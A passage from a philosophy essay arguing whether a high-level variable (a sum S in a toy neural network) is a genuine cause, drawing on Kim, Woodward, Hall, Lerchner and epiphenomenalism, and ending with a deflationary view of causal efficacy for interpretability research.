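|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, described by neurons | Yes | No |
| Arithmetic, described by sum and difference | They are not among the events | Yes |
| Transfer of energy in the chip | No | No |
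| A chain of physical changes in the chip | Only if they share in what the voltages do | Only if it shares in what the voltages do |
| A relation found only in fundamental physics | No | No |

A critic of S wants to conclude that the activations are causes and S is not. Only the first row gives that result, and it rests on the assumption, made without argument, that the neurons are basic.

### What the sciences do, and what that settles

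Production may be hard to find in physics too. Bertrand Russell argued in 1912 that advanced sciences have no use for the notion of a cause. Their laws relate the states of a system at different times, and often let us calculate the earlier state from the later one as easily as the reverse. Defenders of production can answer that energy and momentum are legitimate physical quantities whose movements physicists track. But Hall notes that even the classical laws of colliding bodies allow double prevention, since one collision can prevent a second that would have prevented a third. An account that recognized only transfers would miss that the third collision depends on the first.

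Interventionists conclude that causation should not be defined in terms of production. A clinical trial can establish that a drug lowers blood pressure without anyone tracing a transfer of momentum from the pill to the artery. According to *Pluralism in the Philosophy of Causation* (2009), Woodward wants one concept of causation that works in as many disciplines as possible. A concept that excluded nerve signals from the causes of movement could not be used that widely. Woodward distinguishes total, direct and contributing causes, but defines them all by what would happen under interventions.

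A critic can accept all this and still object that manipulation may be how scientists find causes without being what makes something a cause, just as a thermometer reading shows the temperature but is not the temperature itself. The critic can add that dependence holds because of facts about production. The bombing depends on Billy's shot because of what the enemy's guns would otherwise have done to Suzy's plane. Likewise, the output depends on S because each pair of activations would produce its own sum. A list of what every pair would do therefore explains the dependence without giving S a causal role.

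Interventionism is also circular by design, so it is poorly placed to say what causation ultimately is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* discusses two proposals, by Alexander Reutlinger and Luke Glynn, to replace interventions with small miracles. We would suppose that X takes another value, in breach of the laws of nature, and work out what follows. According to the entry, this probably would not always give the same results as Woodward's account. Miracles would not help with S in any case, because suspending a law of nature can't make 1 and 2 add up to 6.

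The critic is right that successful practice leaves the metaphysical question open. But anyone who says that dependence is not enough for causation needs an account of production on which the causes they accept, such as activations or neurons, produce their effects. The table gives little reason to expect an account that counts activations as causes but not S.

### Whether the activations are in the machine at all

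Both sides have assumed that h1 really is 1 on a given run. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) denies that such facts are part of the machine's physics. He holds that physical quantities vary continuously, and that a computation exists only when someone, whom he calls the mapmaker, divides them into a finite set of meaningful symbols. He is arguing against the claim that computation could give rise to consciousness, but his premises also bear on whether variables like h1 are causes.

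Lerchner gives the example of a sequence of voltages that can be read as a melody, as the same melody backwards, or as a stream of share prices. Nothing in the voltages favours one reading. He extends the point to neural networks, because the numbers in their vectors are also symbols from a finite code. A logic gate switches when a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would still switch if the symbol stood for nothing, so the symbol's meaning plays no causal role.

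Lerchner's argument differs from Kim's, though it sounds similar. Lerchner cites Kim once, for causal closure, to argue that an experience must be physical to cause someone to report it. He never mentions the exclusion argument. He could hardly apply it to computation, because Kim assumes that the higher-level facts supervene on the physical ones, and Lerchner says that the causal dynamics of a computation do not supervene on the machine's physics. For him, activations are as conventional as the meaning of the soprano's word, so if he is right, h1 is no more a physical cause than S is.

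His reasoning about logic gates is a test of dependence. We keep the voltages as they are, change what they mean, and see that the machine behaves the same way. This is a fair test for meanings, since people can change a convention without touching the chip. If we agree to read every stored number as twice its usual value, the hidden units hold 2, 4 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 5, S is 6, and the output is 16, but no voltage has changed.

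Even under the new convention, with h3 left alone, the four states that we used to call (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0) still lead to the same final state of the machine, and the state we called (4, 2) still leads to a different one. Changing the convention changes the number we use for the group but not which states belong to it, since that depends on the machine. Lerchner himself accepts that it is a physical fact that a transistor settles at a stable voltage. Given those stable states, it is also a physical fact which of them have the same effect.

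The same reply applies to his example of a voltage that rises from 2.0 to 2.1 volts. He says the change is real in the physics but invisible in the computation, because the mapmaker has decided to treat the two voltages as one symbol. Engineers did choose the design, but once the chip exists, the next gate responds in nearly the same way to both voltages whether or not anyone is reading it.

Published responses to Lerchner differ over how much of the argument to accept. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts all of it and adds further conditions that a mapmaker must meet. Others reject the premise that only an experiencing subject can supply the division into symbols, on the grounds that it assumes what Lerchner set out to prove. The account of computation that Geiger and colleagues defend also conflicts with Lerchner's view, since it grounds computation in a system's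 causal structure. Lerchner's worry still partly applies to that account, because someone has to choose the translation, and the triviality theorem shows what happens when that choice is unrestricted. The worry applies much less to a variable like S, because we can find its groups of states by swapping one state for another and observing what the machine does.

### Whether anything depends on efficacy

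Perhaps S does not need efficacy. Most philosophers treat epiphenomenalism as absurd because it seems to imply that people lack agency and know little about their own minds. Baysan's *Rejecting Epiphobia* defends the view against both objections.

In the toy network, a probe could report the value of S correctly even if S had no effects. When the probe reads h1 and h2 and reports 3, the report matches S even if only the activations caused it, because the activations also fix S. This counts against the objection that nobody could learn the value of S if S had no effects, since no information would pass from S to the observer.

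We can treat mental states in the same way. People's reports about their beliefs could be reliable because brain states cause the reports and also fix the beliefs. Evolution could favour creatures with beliefs because it favours the brain states that fix those beliefs. An intelligible link between brain states and beliefs would explain both facts without the mental causation that is supposed to explain them.

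Explaining why reports about a variable are true then depends on understanding why the lower-level values fix that variable. We can see why 1 and 2 fix a sum of 3. But if an unexplained law attached a further property to the pair, we would not understand why reports agreed with that property. Making the property a cause would not help unless we could also see why it caused *true* reports. For interpretability, knowing how activations fix a variable can therefore matter more than knowing whether the variable is a cause. Researchers know how activations fix any variable that an alignment map defines, but they do not yet know how activations fix "what the model believes".

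### The deflationary position

A deflationist about S says that interpretability needs no further fact about efficacy. If researchers knew the result of every possible patch on the toy network, which realizers of S are interchangeable, and which parts of each patch changed the output, they could predict the output on new inputs, explain why it was 10 and not 7, and change it by changing S. If a philosopher with perfect insight then told them whether S is efficacious or idle, they would not revise any of their predictions, and any plan to repair the network that would have worked before would still work.

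This position claims less than Woodward's maxim. The maxim implies that there is no difference for the philosopher to report, whereas a deflationist can allow that there may be one and deny only that it matters to the research. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) takes a compatible view, that the philosophy of causation should describe the many ways events can be bound together rather than look for *the* causal relation. On this view, whether the output depends on S and whether a continuous process runs from S to the output are separate questions, and each may have a clear answer. It would be a mistake to expect a third answer about whether S is *really* a cause.

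Researchers do sometimes seem to care about production. Suppose a unit u holds S, and a backup unit v holds S if u is 0 and holds 0 otherwise. The output is u + v + h3. On the input (1, 2, 5), u is 3, v is 0 and the output is 8. If we set u to 0, v rises to 3 and the output is still 8. As with Suzy's rock, u helps produce the output, but removing it doesn't change the output. A researcher who only removed units would wrongly conclude that u was irrelevant.

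The deflationist can describe the case without mentioning production. If we hold v at 0 and then remove u, the output falls to 5, but removing v on an ordinary run leaves the output at 8. These results show which unit was in use. So the deflationist's position is plausible only if "what the tests show" includes combinations of interventions, not just a single accuracy score.

A critic may accept this for prediction and control but not for explanation. If S is idle, then "the output was 10 because S was 6" seems to cite something that had nothing to do with the output. But we naturally say that the bombing succeeded partly because Billy shot down the enemy, and on Hall's distinction, dependence alone justifies this. If explanations had to cite producers, we would have to give up this one and the usual explanation of why muscles contract.

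For deflationists, "S is a cause of the output" means that the output depends on S in the ways the interventions have shown. So, like those who accept Woodward's maxim, they cannot offer a successful patch as evidence against Kim. They also cannot apply the result to a debate about productive efficacy itself, such as whether an agent's decisions must produce its movements.
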